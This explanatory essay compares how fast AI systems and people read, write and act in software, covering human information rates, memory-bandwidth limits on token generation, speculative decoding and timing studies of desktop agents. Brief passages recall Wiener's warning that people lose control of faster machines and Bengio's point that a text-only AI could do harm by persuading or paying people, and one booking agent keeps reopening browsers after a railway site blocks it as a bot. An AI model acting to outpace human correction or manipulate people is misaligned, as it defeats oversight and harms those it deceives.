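# Speed and data access: where AI systems have the advantage over people in digital environments

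## The claim and where it comes from

A digital environment is any setting where both observation and action happen through software, such as the web, a market's trading system or an office computer. People now spend much of the day working, shopping, arguing and relaxing in these environments. Learning systems also operate there, such as the recommender system that picks the next video on a phone or the chatbot that drafts an email. A learning system gets its behaviour from data, while an ordinary program follows rules that someone wrote.

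Since at least 1960, researchers have argued that fast machines hold built-in advantages over the people who use them. Applied to digital environments, the argument bundles three statements:

1. Learning systems act faster than people there.
2. They have access to more data than a person could take in.
3. People already spend so much time there that the first two statements matter now, without any wait for capable robots.

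The three can come apart. A system could be fast and badly informed, or fast and well informed in a place nobody visits.

Claims about speed and data access usually appear together. *Managing AI Risks* (2023), a paper on the dangers of more capable AI, states in a single sentence that AI systems can act faster than people, absorb more knowledge and communicate at far higher bandwidth. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) estimates the difference in data. A person has less than a million hours in which to learn, since a million hours is about 114 years. GPT-3, a 2020 language model (a system trained to predict text), was trained on more than 400 billion tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. Griffiths calculates that someone talking without pause at 150 words a minute would need over 5,000 years to produce that much text. He counts each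 token as a whole word, but a token is about three quarters of an English word, so the figure is nearer 3,800 years, still far longer than a human life.

Griffiths also argues that people learn well from little data because they had to. Anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived long enough to see them. Improvement per example is usually called sample efficiency. A learner with poor sample efficiency needs more data, so for AI systems, access to more data is partly an advantage and partly a requirement.

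The third statement is about people and doesn't depend on how fast the machines are. It matters because a system doesn't need a body to deal with people who are already at a screen. Bengio notes in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that a system skilled only in language could still do harm by persuading or paying people to act for it.

### Why digital environments suit software

In the early 1990s the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that AI research should build on mobile robots. Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, replied that operating systems and databases are also real environments, in which a program can act without a body. He called such programs softbots, and his example was one under development at the University of Washington that worked inside the UNIX operating system. Softbots cost little to build, and researchers can run systematic experiments on them with modest effort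 and expertise. They also avoid the problems of perception and movement that take up much of a roboticist's time.

Etzioni was defending a research programme, but the same properties help a system in everyday use. A click takes very few resources, so software can retry a failed action many times. The environment can also keep a record of everything that happens in it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, point out that developers can store a system's stream of inputs and outputs, share it and replay it to train other systems. They also warn that a record of someone else's actions may not contain enough causal information for a learner to work out how to make decisions itself.

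The owner of any digital environment can shut software out. Around Black Friday 2026, the advertising group Dentsu gave two shopping agents a credit card and sent them to large American retailers. The agents completed 22 orders, but Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access* reports that one retailer blocked all 158 of their requests to browse its site and another let through three of nearly 150. The bank flagged four of the purchases as possible fraud, and a person had to clear them.

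### One train ticket, several kinds of speed

"Faster" has several meanings, which one ordinary errand can distinguish. Indian Railways sells short-notice tickets under a scheme called Tatkal. Sales for air-conditioned coaches open at 10 am on the day before travel, and buyers compete intensely for tickets. *The Tatkal test for AI agent Instinct* (Kawale, 2026) describes giving the booking task to Instinct, an AI agent. An agent is a language model run in a loop of observing, choosing an action and seeing the result. Instinct observed web pages and acted by clicking and typing.

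The agent crashed twice before it opened a browser. When sales opened, the railway's website flagged it as a rogue bot and blocked it. (The site blocks roughly 46% of its incoming traffic as suspected bots.) The agent opened a new browser every 30 seconds and was rejected 30 times across 22 sessions before the page loaded, 11 minutes after sales opened. At 10:14 it scanned 34 trains between Mumbai and Pune. It found no Tatkal seats on Kawale's preferred train and moved to his second choice within 18 seconds. It took four and a half minutes to get from login to the payment page and three more to deliver the ticket, during which Kawale himself had to enter a PIN and pay. He got a middle berth 21 minutes after sales opened.

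Those 21 minutes are the wall-clock time, which is how long the task took from start to finish, including waiting. Latency is the delay between a request or event and the response to it, such as the 18 seconds between a full train and the next choice. Serial speed is the pace of a single chain of dependent steps. The agent could not fill in the passenger form before choosing a train, or pay before filling in the form, so the four and a half minutes from login to payment reflect serial speed, including the website's own delays. Throughput is the amount of work finished per unit of time, however many workers share it. If a hundred copies of the agent had each made such a booking at the same time, and the website had let them all in, together they would have delivered nearly five tickets a minute, though each passenger would still have waited 21 minutes.

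So the same system can lead on one measure and trail on another. Few people could read through 34 trains and choose a fallback much faster than this agent did. But it was slow at getting through a form, and it took more than twice Kawale's two-minute target. Nobody timed a person making the same booking that morning, so the comparison is loose. As a rough guide to human speed on a simpler task, Uber's chief financial officer says people need around 50 seconds to book a ride. TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off* reports that figure and also says that people booked 320 million Uber rides in the week of Halloween 2026, while agents booked four.

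Agents do better than people when the work is mostly waiting. *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks*, in The Indian Express, describes a reporter's attempt to book a table at a 12-seat restaurant in California where other diners took every slot immediately. Two agents failed repeatedly before one reached the confirmation screen. A person could click as quickly but would have had to sit at the screen for days to be there at the right moment.

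### From Wiener's warning to a table of six advantages

The worry about speed is older than language models. Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people can lose control of a machine simply because they are slower than it, even if it is no more intelligent than they are. If the machine finishes its task before anyone understands how it works, criticism comes too late to change anything.

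Half a century later the argument had become an inventory. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, surveyed what a mind running on a computer might have over a biological one. He sorted the factors into hardware, self-improvement, co-operation, and the handicaps of human reasoning. His subjects were hypothetical: human-level AI, and "uploads", meaning human minds transferred into software. Still, his treatment of speed is more careful than most that followed. A small edge in serial speed accumulates, he notes, and a mind that runs 10% faster gains more than a month over a year. But computers were by then gaining power mainly by adding processors that work in parallel, and parallel power does not always buy speed. The limit is Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel, then *n* processors finish it faster than one processor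 by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If nine-tenths of a job can be done in parallel, a thousand processors finish it just under ten times faster than one would, and adding more can never push the speedup past ten. Extra processors may be more useful for taking on a larger problem than for finishing the same one sooner. Sotala sees a similar pattern in companies and governments, which can add people to do more at once but cannot make any of them think faster.

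The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the idea its best-known form. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints his list of ten advantages, five in hardware and five in software. The first, and the one people remember, is processing speed. Neurons peak at about 200 Hz, or 200 cycles a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 GHz, or two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times as fast. Bostrom infers that a brain can take at most about a hundred sequential steps in anything it does in under a second, so it has to do a great deal in parallel. However, the speed of individual components is a poor guide to how quickly a whole system finishes a thought. Bostrom also granted that the brain's total computing power still compared favourably with that of digital computers.

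The software advantages Bostrom described have held up better. A program can make any number of exact copies of itself if there is enough hardware, whereas a child starts out knowing nothing of what its parents learned. Copies could also share memories, so a billion of them would all have what any one had learned in the previous hour. Bostrom added that this requires the copies to store what they know in a common format.

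He used these points to develop the idea of speed superintelligence. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of reading notes on the book, gives his definition as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. His example is an emulated human brain, which would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon if it ran at ten thousand times human speed. At a million times human speed, it would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

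Bostrom distinguished speed superintelligence from collective superintelligence, which comes from many smaller minds working together, and from quality superintelligence, which can do things people in practice cannot do at any speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group on his book, illustrates the difference between speed and collective superintelligence with an internet search. One person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one person would. The first case is a gain in serial speed. The ten searchers gain throughput, because they could answer ten questions in the time one person answers one.

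The current version of the inventory is a table of six advantages, compiled by Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind. They chose properties that grow as computers become more powerful. All six have forerunners in the older lists.

| Genewein and colleagues | Nearest item in Bostrom's list, from AI Impacts | Nearest item in Sotala |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Data flow from added sensors | Communication at higher bandwidth |
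| Internal processing speed | Speed and number of computing elements | Serial and parallel power |
| Working memory and memorisation | Storage capacity | Increased memory |
| Substrate independence (moving between computers) | Reconfigurable hardware | Hardware upgrades |
| Lossless replication | Duplicability | Copyability |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Memory sharing | Transfer of skills |

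Both earlier lists gave a prominent place to perfect co-operation between copies and to minds that redesign themselves. The new table includes neither, and the paper treats self-improvement separately, as one possible route to more capable systems. The table's entries are closer to engineering, and some describe existing products. Today's language models, for example, can take in several books in seconds, according to the paper.

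Genewein and colleagues also list drawbacks. Analogue computation, which brains rely on, could in principle use less energy. They also cite Neil Lawrence's objection that people form deep models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little at a time. A machine with plenty of bandwidth might never need such abstractions and so might never acquire them. The researchers answer that training on human text seems to transfer some human abstractions, but leave open whether it transfers enough.

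### Which parts can be measured today

Testers can already check the first statement one task at a time by counting the tokens a model writes per second, measuring the latency of its first response, and timing it against a person on a whole errand. Developers can check part of the second statement because they know how much text a model trained on, but that total does not show how much of the text the model can use. Time-use surveys and device logs record how long people spend on screens, so checking the third statement does not require a theory of machine intelligence.

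Speed superintelligence can't yet be tested this way. The term means human-level ability in every area at faster than human speed, so a fair timing would need a system that can do everything a person can. The expectation that all six advantages will widen is also a forecast, because it depends on computing power continuing to grow.

Widely quoted speed multipliers need the same caution. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a future "powerful AI" that takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He co-founded Anthropic, which builds such models, so his numbers are often repeated. Later in the essay, he describes the systems as running "hundreds of times faster" than people, and then as taking ten cognitive actions for each human one. These figures all come from a definition or a thought experiment, not from measurements. Amodei also notes in his definition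 that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may slow the system down, but people who repeat the number tend to leave this out. In Kawale's booking, the railway's bot filter alone accounted for more than half of the 21 minutes.

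## How fast a model reads, reasons and writes

Measuring how much faster software is than a person requires a human rate for comparison, and psychologists have measured several. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies of silent reading with 18,573 participants. Adults average 238 words a minute for English non-fiction and 260 for fiction, which uses shorter words. Most people read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute. Textbooks long gave 300 as the normal rate, based on early experiments in which university students read short, easy passages. Speed-reading courses promise far more, but readers can't exceed 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. The eyes stop four or five times a second and take in seven or eight letters clearly at each stop, which works out to roughly 280 words a minute.

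Speech is slower, at 140 to 180 words a minute for audiobook narrators and an average of 183 for people reading aloud. Typing is slower still. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) timed 168,000 volunteers, who averaged just under 52 words a minute. The fastest tenth typed above about 78 and the slowest tenth below about 26. *How do people type on mobile devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues) found an average of 36 words a minute on phones among 37,370 volunteers.

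The keyboard figure of 52 words a minute probably overstates how fast the general population types. Dhakal and colleagues' volunteers came from a website for people who wanted to test their typing, and 72% of them had taken a typing course. They also memorised each sentence before typing it, so anyone who has to work out what to write will be slower.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, convert many activities into bits so that tasks as different as typing and solving a puzzle can be compared on one scale. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. To find a person's rate, they ask how many different things the person could have done in the time, allow for some being more likely than others, and ignore variations that make no difference to the task. For example, how hard a typist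 hits a key doesn't count, because the text comes out the same.

For an advanced typist at 120 words a minute, the sum is

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

The last factor is small, even though a keyboard has dozens of keys, because English is so predictable that each new character settles only about one yes-or-no question's worth of doubt. Typists rely on that predictability and slow down sharply when typing random characters. The average volunteer in Dhakal and colleagues' study typed 52 words a minute, which is only about 4 bits a second.

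Zheng and Meister use contests that separate taking information in from acting on it to examine whether slow fingers limit the speed of human thought. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record holder inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits at just under 12 bits a second. The champion at memorising a shuffled pack of cards reached about 18 bits a second, and the champion at strings of ones and zeros reached about 5. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister argues that people perceive and move at matching rates, so neither the fingers nor the larynx can be slowing them down much.

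Zheng and Meister's figure of ten bits a second is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and some of the rates they list are well above it. They put reading at 28 to 45 bits a second and quick recognition of objects at 30 to 50. Reading falls to about 20 bits a second if we assume Brysbaert's 238 words a minute and one bit per character. Their figure for speech, 39, comes from *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019), which compared 17 languages. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* explains that this kind of rate is the information in a syllable, which ranges from 5 to 8 bits, multiplied by the number of syllables spoken per second. Yet Zheng and Meister put listening to English at only 13 bits a second. Much of that gap probably comes from how the bits are counted, because one bit per character already allows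 for everything a listener can guess from context. The human rate is therefore uncertain by a factor of several, but this uncertainty is small compared with the speeds of digital equipment.

Critics mostly object to what the measure leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that it omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that counting them would give a vastly higher rate. For conscious tasks, he found the argument "pretty airtight". In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle estimates the missing part at about 465 bits a second, based on fourteen groups of joints, each in one of ten positions and updated ten times a second. Angle writes for Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and has a commercial interest in high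 data rates. The estimate also treats the joints as independent and every position as equally likely, both of which raise the figure.

Angle is more convincing when he says that experience is richer than the decisions it leads to. He imagines a game in which a player throws a ball left for a picture of a cat and right for a dog. The player makes a one-bit decision for each picture, but also sees a whole scene, aims and corrects the throw.

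Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, offers a way to reconcile the two sides. The figure of 10 bits a second measures changes in what a person is trying to do, such as which face of the cube to turn next. The rest comes from trained movements, touch and the mechanics of the cube. People who already share a situation can also convey a great deal in a short remark. All the existing estimates come from behaviour, so Jiang leaves open whether a faster stream of plans runs inside the head without reaching behaviour. If there is no such stream, a brain implant won't bring people up to machine speed. Zheng and Meister predict that someone with a high-bandwidth implant would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would work just as well.

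The narrow measure is more useful in a digital environment because a website receives a person's keystrokes and clicks, but none of the information the body processes to sit upright.

### Neurons and transistors

These numbers also weaken the familiar comparison in which transistors switch about ten million times as fast as neurons. Zheng and Meister estimate that a neuron in the cortex fires a few times a second and conveys about 2 bits each time. One neuron can therefore transmit around 10 bits a second, as much as a whole person with about a hundred billion neurons, so the speed of individual neurons isn't what sets the pace of human thought.

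The organisation of the brain matters much more. The six million cone cells in a single eye work in parallel, and each can transmit about 270 bits a second, giving the eye a capacity of 1.6 billion bits a second. But deliberate thought seems to take one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, though examining them all together would be a great advantage. Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why people can't think many thoughts in parallel.

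In computers, too, the whole system works much more slowly than its parts. A chip that runs at two billion cycles a second and writes 80 tokens a second uses 25 million cycles per token. At that rate, the model writes about 70 times as fast as an average typist, far less than ten million times as fast.

### Reading in parallel, writing in sequence

A language model is a stack of layers, each containing a large set of numbers called weights, which are fixed during training. To process a token, the chip turns it into a list of numbers and passes that list through the layers in order, multiplying it by the weights in each. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

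Engineers split the work into two phases, prefill and decode. Prefill is the first pass over the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can fetch each weight from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens together. The layers still have to run in order, but each layer processes the whole prompt at once. Decode is the writing phase. The model can't start on the tenth token of an answer until it has chosen the ninth, so the chip has to fetch the weights and run every layer again for each new token.

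The chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill can run. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 200 billion operations per token. On a chip that can do four quadrillion (4 × 10^15) operations a second, it could read at most 20,000 tokens a second, or about 900,000 words a minute. At that rate it would read a 100,000-word novel in under seven seconds, while a person reading 260 words a minute would need almost six and a half hours. Real chips run below their peak speed, and long texts require extra computation to relate each token to all the earlier ones. Even if these factors made reading ten times slower, the model would finish the novel in just over a minute. The speed advantage is largest in reading, though a model that reads a text quickly won't necessarily use everything in it.

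### A ceiling on writing speed

In the writing phase the arithmetic for a single token is light, and the chip spends most of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. That gives a simple upper limit. Let *B* be the number of bytes of weights the model uses for each token, and *W* the memory bandwidth, meaning the number of bytes the chip can fetch per second. One token needs at least *B*/*W* seconds, so for a single request

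tokens per second ≤ *W* / *B*.

Many models use only some of their weights for each token, and only these active weights have to be fetched from memory. If the chip has to fetch 100 GB per token and its memory delivers 8 TB a second, each token takes at least 12.5 milliseconds. The model can therefore write at most 80 tokens a second, or about 3,600 words a minute, which is some 70 times the average typing speed and 15 times the average reading speed. By Zheng and Meister's formula, this rate is about 300 bits a second, compared with 10 for an advanced typist.

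Actual speeds are lower because the chip also has to fetch the intermediate results it keeps for every earlier token, and these grow as a conversation gets longer. A company can spread a model over several chips to combine their bandwidth, but the chips then have to exchange results at every layer, which takes time.

A chip can also fetch the weights once to serve many users' requests together. This greatly increases the chip's throughput but doesn't speed up any single answer. Each user may even wait slightly longer, because the chip has more to do between tokens.

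### Reasoning before the answer

At 3,600 words a minute, a model would write a 300-word answer in five seconds. However, many current models first write out a chain of reasoning, which the user may see only in summary or not at all. They generate this reasoning one token at a time, just as they do the answer.

If the model writes 10,000 hidden tokens before a 400-token answer, the whole job takes 130 seconds at 80 tokens a second. A person typing the same answer, about 300 words, at 50 words a minute needs six minutes. The hidden tokens reduce the model's speed advantage from 72 times to under three, and about 28,000 of them would eliminate it.

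This comparison favors the person, because the six minutes include no time for thinking. Someone who had to work out the answer might need an hour, or might never find it. Tokens per second measures how fast a model produces text, but on a hard question most of that text isn't the answer, so the total time to an answer is the more useful figure to quote. Reading 300 words at 238 words a minute adds another 75 seconds.

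Agents make the delay worse because they call the model repeatedly, and each call has to wait for the one before. Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* (2026) describes how these waits pushed the leading companies to compete on speed. Thibault Sottiaux, who works on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, recalled that six months earlier everyone had called it slow and unusable. Angela Jiang of Anthropic singled out computer use, where a model operates a screen as a person would, as an area that needs faster models.

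### Ways to write faster, and what they cost

Engineers can get round the ceiling by making each fetch of the weights yield more than one token. In speculative decoding, a small, quick model guesses the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses together, just as it would read a prompt, and keeps them up to the first one it rejects. Each check also produces one token of the large model's own. If every guess has an independent chance *a* of passing and the small model makes *k* guesses, the average number of tokens per check is

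1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*^*k*.

With four guesses, each with an 80% chance of being accepted, a round produces about 3.4 tokens on average. If the small model has to fetch 2 GB for each guess, a round takes 13.5 milliseconds instead of 12.5, and the maximum speed rises from 80 to about 250 tokens a second. A suitable rule for accepting guesses leaves the quality of the text unchanged. The chip wastes arithmetic on rejected guesses, which matters little if it is otherwise idle but a good deal if it is already busy with other users. The gain also shrinks when the text is hard to predict.

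A more direct way is to reduce *B*. A model that fetches 10 GB per token has a ceiling of 800 tokens a second on the same chip. Developers can do this by training a smaller model, storing each weight with fewer digits, or building a large model that uses only a few of its parts for each token. Small models usually know less and reason less well, and storing weights with fewer digits makes a model somewhat less accurate. A large model that uses a few parts at a time still has to keep all of them in memory, since the next token may need different ones. Newer training methods can recover some of the lost ability. In May 2026 Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash, which it advertised as four times as fast as other leading models in its class. According to Journal du Net, it also beat Google's own Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of agents.

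Special chips raise *W* instead. Cerebras builds processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, with the memory on the wafer. Nakamura (2026), in *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent’s last 18 boots*, describes the Cerebras CS-4 system, which links three of these processors for a combined bandwidth of 129.6 petabytes a second, about 16,000 times the 8 TB a second in the example above. Cerebras reports more than 4,400 tokens a second, or nearly 200,000 words a minute, for each user on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

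Much of this speed comes from the choice of model, because GPT-OSS-120B uses only about 5 billion of its weights for each token. Even if each weight took up a full byte, the chip that reads 8 TB of memory a second could run it at up to about 1,600 tokens a second. So 4,400 tokens a second can't be used as an estimate of a large leading model's speed.

The bandwidth is also thousands of times higher than the system's output speed would suggest. Dividing 129.6 petabytes a second by 5 GB per token gives a ceiling of about 26 million tokens a second. One likely reason for the gap is that a token can be in only one layer at a time, so a single request never uses all of the memory at once. Once weights arrive this quickly, the long chain of dependent steps becomes the limit. The drawbacks are specialised hardware and limited space. Memory on the processor holds much less than separate memory chips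 do, so a large model needs several wafers. Cerebras designed the CS-4 so that another machine can do the prefill. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a deal with Cerebras for 750 megawatts of low-latency computing.

Customers can also pay for speed. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced a fast mode for its Opus model that produced 2.5 times as many tokens a second, with the same intelligence, for an extra charge. OpenAI followed in March with a mode that ran GPT-5.4 at 1.5 times its usual speed in Codex. A provider can offer this by letting fewer customers share each chip, which raises the cost per customer. Even at normal speed, reasoning is expensive compared with answering. Opus 4.8, released in May, cost $25 per million output tokens. If hidden reasoning tokens count as output, 10,000 of them add 25 cents to an answer that would otherwise cost one cent.

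The table applies these rates to the 300-word answer. The times leave out the reading of the prompt.

| Who or what writes | Hidden tokens | Tokens per second | Time | Lead over the typist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person typing 50 words a minute | none | about 1 | 360 s | – |
| Model at the 80-token ceiling | none | 80 | 5 s | 72 times |
| Same model, reasoning first | 10,000 | 80 | 130 s | 2.8 times |
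| Same, in a mode 2.5 times as fast | 10,000 | 200 | 52 s | 7 times |
| Same, with speculative decoding | 10,000 | 250 | 42 s | 9 times |
| Smaller model at Cerebras's rate | 10,000 | 4,400 | 2.4 s | 150 times |

The last three rows are alternatives, and their gains don't simply multiply, since a provider's fast mode may already use speculative decoding. A smaller model may need more reasoning to reach the same answer, or may not reach it at all. An agent also has to wait for the tools it calls. Nat Ives of Nvidia told Journal du Net that these tools often determine the agent's speed, and Nakamura makes the same point about slow tests and restarts.

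### A case for narrow bandwidth

Neil Lawrence argues that a slow communication channel pushes people to form abstractions. He bases this argument on a ratio he calls the embodiment factor, which compares how much an entity can compute with how much it can communicate (*Living Together*, 2017).

The teaching notes *R255* illustrate differences in communication speed with Jean-Dominique Bauby, who wrote a book while almost completely paralysed. Each word took him two minutes, and he worked four hours a day for ten months. He could communicate about 6 bits a minute, compared with about 2,000 for an ordinary speaker and billions for a computer. The speaker's rate is 33 bits a second, close to Coupé and colleagues' figure. The notes also estimate how long each would need to communicate one second of its own computation. A computer would need 20 minutes, a person 5 billion years and Bauby 15 trillion,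 which puts people much closer to Bauby than to a computer.

Lawrence (2026) still uses these figures, which are best treated as rough estimates. He puts the brain at 10^18 calculations a second, which nobody has measured. At one bit per calculation and 2,000 bits a minute, the human figure is closer to one billion years than five billion. This correction hardly matters because the gap between people and computers is so wide.

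Because people can convey so little information at a time, a speaker has to choose well what to pass on. A model of the listener helps the speaker leave out what the listener already knows, and general concepts let one word cover many cases. A machine that can send everything has less need of either. Genewein and colleagues report the argument that any abstractions it did form might be less coarse than people's.

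In *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, Futrell and Hahn (2025) simulated codes that limit how much the earlier part of a message reveals about the later part. These codes broke messages into separate, meaningful pieces much like words and phrases. In real languages, the earlier part of a message also revealed less about the later part than in the artificial alternatives used for comparison. The results support the idea that a bottleneck can give communication its structure, but they don't test whether a system without the bottleneck would fail to form abstractions.

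Lawrence's argument fits language models awkwardly, partly because they learn from text that people have already compressed. A model that has to explain itself in words also faces a bottleneck much more like a person's than a computer's. The 100-billion-weight model does 200 billion operations for each token, or 16 trillion a second at 80 tokens a second, but by Zheng and Meister's formula it writes only about 300 bits a second. At one bit per operation, it would need some 1,700 years to put one second of its computation into text. Lawrence's figure for a person is far longer, but his figure for a computer is only 20 minutes, because he assumes that the machine sends raw data.

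## How long AI agents take over whole computer tasks

A model that writes 70 times as fast as a typist can still take longer than the typist to change the line spacing in a document. An agent does such a job in steps. It takes a screenshot, plans what to do, sends a click or some typing, and waits for the software to respond before it looks again. Its wall-clock time is therefore

time = steps × (observing + planning + acting + waiting),

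where each part in the brackets is an average per step. The number of steps includes wrong turns and retries as well as the steps the task needs. A model that writes faster shortens only the planning.

### Where a minute and a half goes

Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, timed agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in real desktop software, such as tidying a spreadsheet. They picked 50 representative tasks and ran every agent on the same kind of virtual machine. The agents saw only screenshots and acted only through the mouse and keyboard.

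OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, set to reason briefly, averaged 89.5 seconds per task over five runs. The model and the program around it took 76 of those seconds. Carrying out the actions and returning screenshots took another 13, and pauses the agent requested took one. Astra needed about six steps per task, usually with about three actions in each, so a step took about 15 seconds.

Astra wrote about 1,600 tokens per task. At 80 tokens a second, the example rate from the previous section, that would take 20 seconds. If Astra writes at roughly that rate, it spent most of its 76 seconds on something other than writing.

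*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) measured how two agents from 2025, Agent S2 and GTA1, spent their time on 39 OSWorld tasks. Both agents called a large model several times per step. Agent S2 planned each action and then reflected on whether it had worked, while GTA1 drafted several plans in parallel and had a model judge them. These calls took 87% of Agent S2's time and 97% of GTA1's. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions together took about 3% and 1%.

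Within those calls, the agents spent most of the time processing the prompt. Models read far faster than people, but these agents sent the model the whole history of the task at every step, including old screenshots. The prompts kept growing, so late steps could take three times as long as early ones. Agent S2 needed more than 40 minutes and 50 steps to create a user account with access to a single folder, and GTA1 took almost twice as long. In another case, an agent spent 12 minutes double-spacing two paragraphs, which Abhyankar and colleagues estimate a beginner could do in under 30 seconds.

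### Waiting for the screen

Waiting takes up less time, but it is surprisingly hard to eliminate. Most agents pause for a fixed time after each action so that menus can open and pages can load. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, found pauses ranging from zero to 10 seconds in OSWorld's official agent scripts. Too long a pause leaves the agent idle, but if it doesn't wait long enough, it sees a partly drawn screen.

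Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from two or three seconds to less than 30 milliseconds. This reduced the software's share of Astra's time from 13 seconds a task to a third of a second, but the total rose from 89.5 to 99 seconds. Screenshots now arrived before the software had reacted, so the agent had to look again. For example, after opening a "Save As" window, Astra received a screenshot that didn't show the window and requested a second one 5.8 seconds later. Waiting a tenth of a second would have been enough, but current models have little practice with software that responds so quickly.

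The screen can also change while the agent is thinking. Su and colleagues cite an average gap of 6.5 seconds between an OSWorld agent's view of the screen and its next action, during which a pop-up could cover the button it was going to click. They built NightWatch, a small model that monitors the screen continuously. It can interrupt the large model's reasoning, cancel a click whose target has disappeared, or resume a waiting agent once the screen stops changing. On 100 OSWorld tasks, NightWatch reduced the time spent outside reasoning by a third, with about the same success rate. Reasoning takes most of the time, so total task time fell by less than a third.

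### Steps that lead nowhere

The other factor in the formula is the number of steps. Abhyankar and colleagues manually determined the fewest steps a person would need for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks and compared these counts with the published records of 16 agents. The leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary according to the first version of the study, from 2025, and 2.7 to 4.3 times as many according to the current version.

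The newer range isn't a direct count. It comes from an efficiency score,

score = average of (*r* × *h*/*a*) × (1 − *f*/*S*),

where *r* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *h* is the number of steps a person needs and *a* the number the agent took. The last bracket is a penalty: *f* is the average number of steps spent on failed tasks and *S* the most the agent may take. The best agent completed 41.4% of the tasks but scored only 15.6%, and dividing one by the other gives 2.7. The figure of 4.3 comes from a stricter standard, in which several actions count as one step if a person could do them all without looking at the screen again. Both multiples mix detours on successful tasks with effort wasted on failures.

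*UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) compared step counts more directly. Five agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks such as picking a date, and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on longer office workflows, though they completed fewer than a fifth of those workflows. The researchers didn't publish the agents' times. They work for UiPath, which sells automation software and entered three versions of its own agent.

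Retries account for many of the extra steps. When asked to make Bing the default search engine, GTA1 planned the correct click but kept aiming at the wrong part of the window. It used all 100 permitted steps, 72 of them in loops. One loop took 27 minutes and cost $8.47.

More reasoning can save time. Aggarwal and colleagues ran an agent on Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview at low, medium and high levels of reasoning. At the low level, the agent called the model 56 times per task, took 492 seconds and scored 34%. At the medium level, the model wrote 2.6 times as many tokens, but the agent called it only 33 times, finished in 268 seconds and scored 58%. Each call took between eight and nine seconds at both levels, so almost all of the saving came from making fewer calls. At the low level, the agent kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations.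 At the high level, the score rose only to 60%, and the time went back up to 337 seconds.

### From slower than people to faster

Studies that time people and agents on comparable work have produced widely different results. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the least favourable to agents. It tested seven models on 2,910 tiny web tasks built around 97 kinds of control, such as sliders, date pickers and tables. The models either saw only the screen or also received numbered labels, a text description of the page, or tools that act on the page's underlying structure.

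People finished these tasks in 4.8 seconds on average. The fastest set-up, GPT-5.4 mini with numbered labels, took 14.2 seconds per solved task, 3.7 times as long as the person took on the same tasks. The slowest, GPT-5 mini working from the bare screen, took 71.8 seconds, or 21.5 times as long. Extra steps explain little of the gap at the fast end. With labels or a text description, the agents typically used as many steps as the person did, but each step took much longer. A person who sees a switch can flip it in a second or two, while the agent has to send a picture and wait for a reply.

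Agents have caught up with people on OSWorld's longer tasks. In 2025, Abhyankar and colleagues described agents that took tens of minutes on tasks a person could do in a couple of minutes. By September 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues measured average times of 86 seconds for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 89.5 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, compared with a published human median of 112 seconds. The agents also scored higher, at about 88% and 91% respectively, against 72% for people. The comparison is rough because the human median covers all 369 original tasks and the agents' averages cover 50, but it does show that the best models are no longer ten or more times slower than people. Speed still varies a great deal between models. The open model Kimi K3 matched one of Astra's scores but took 4.4 times as long.

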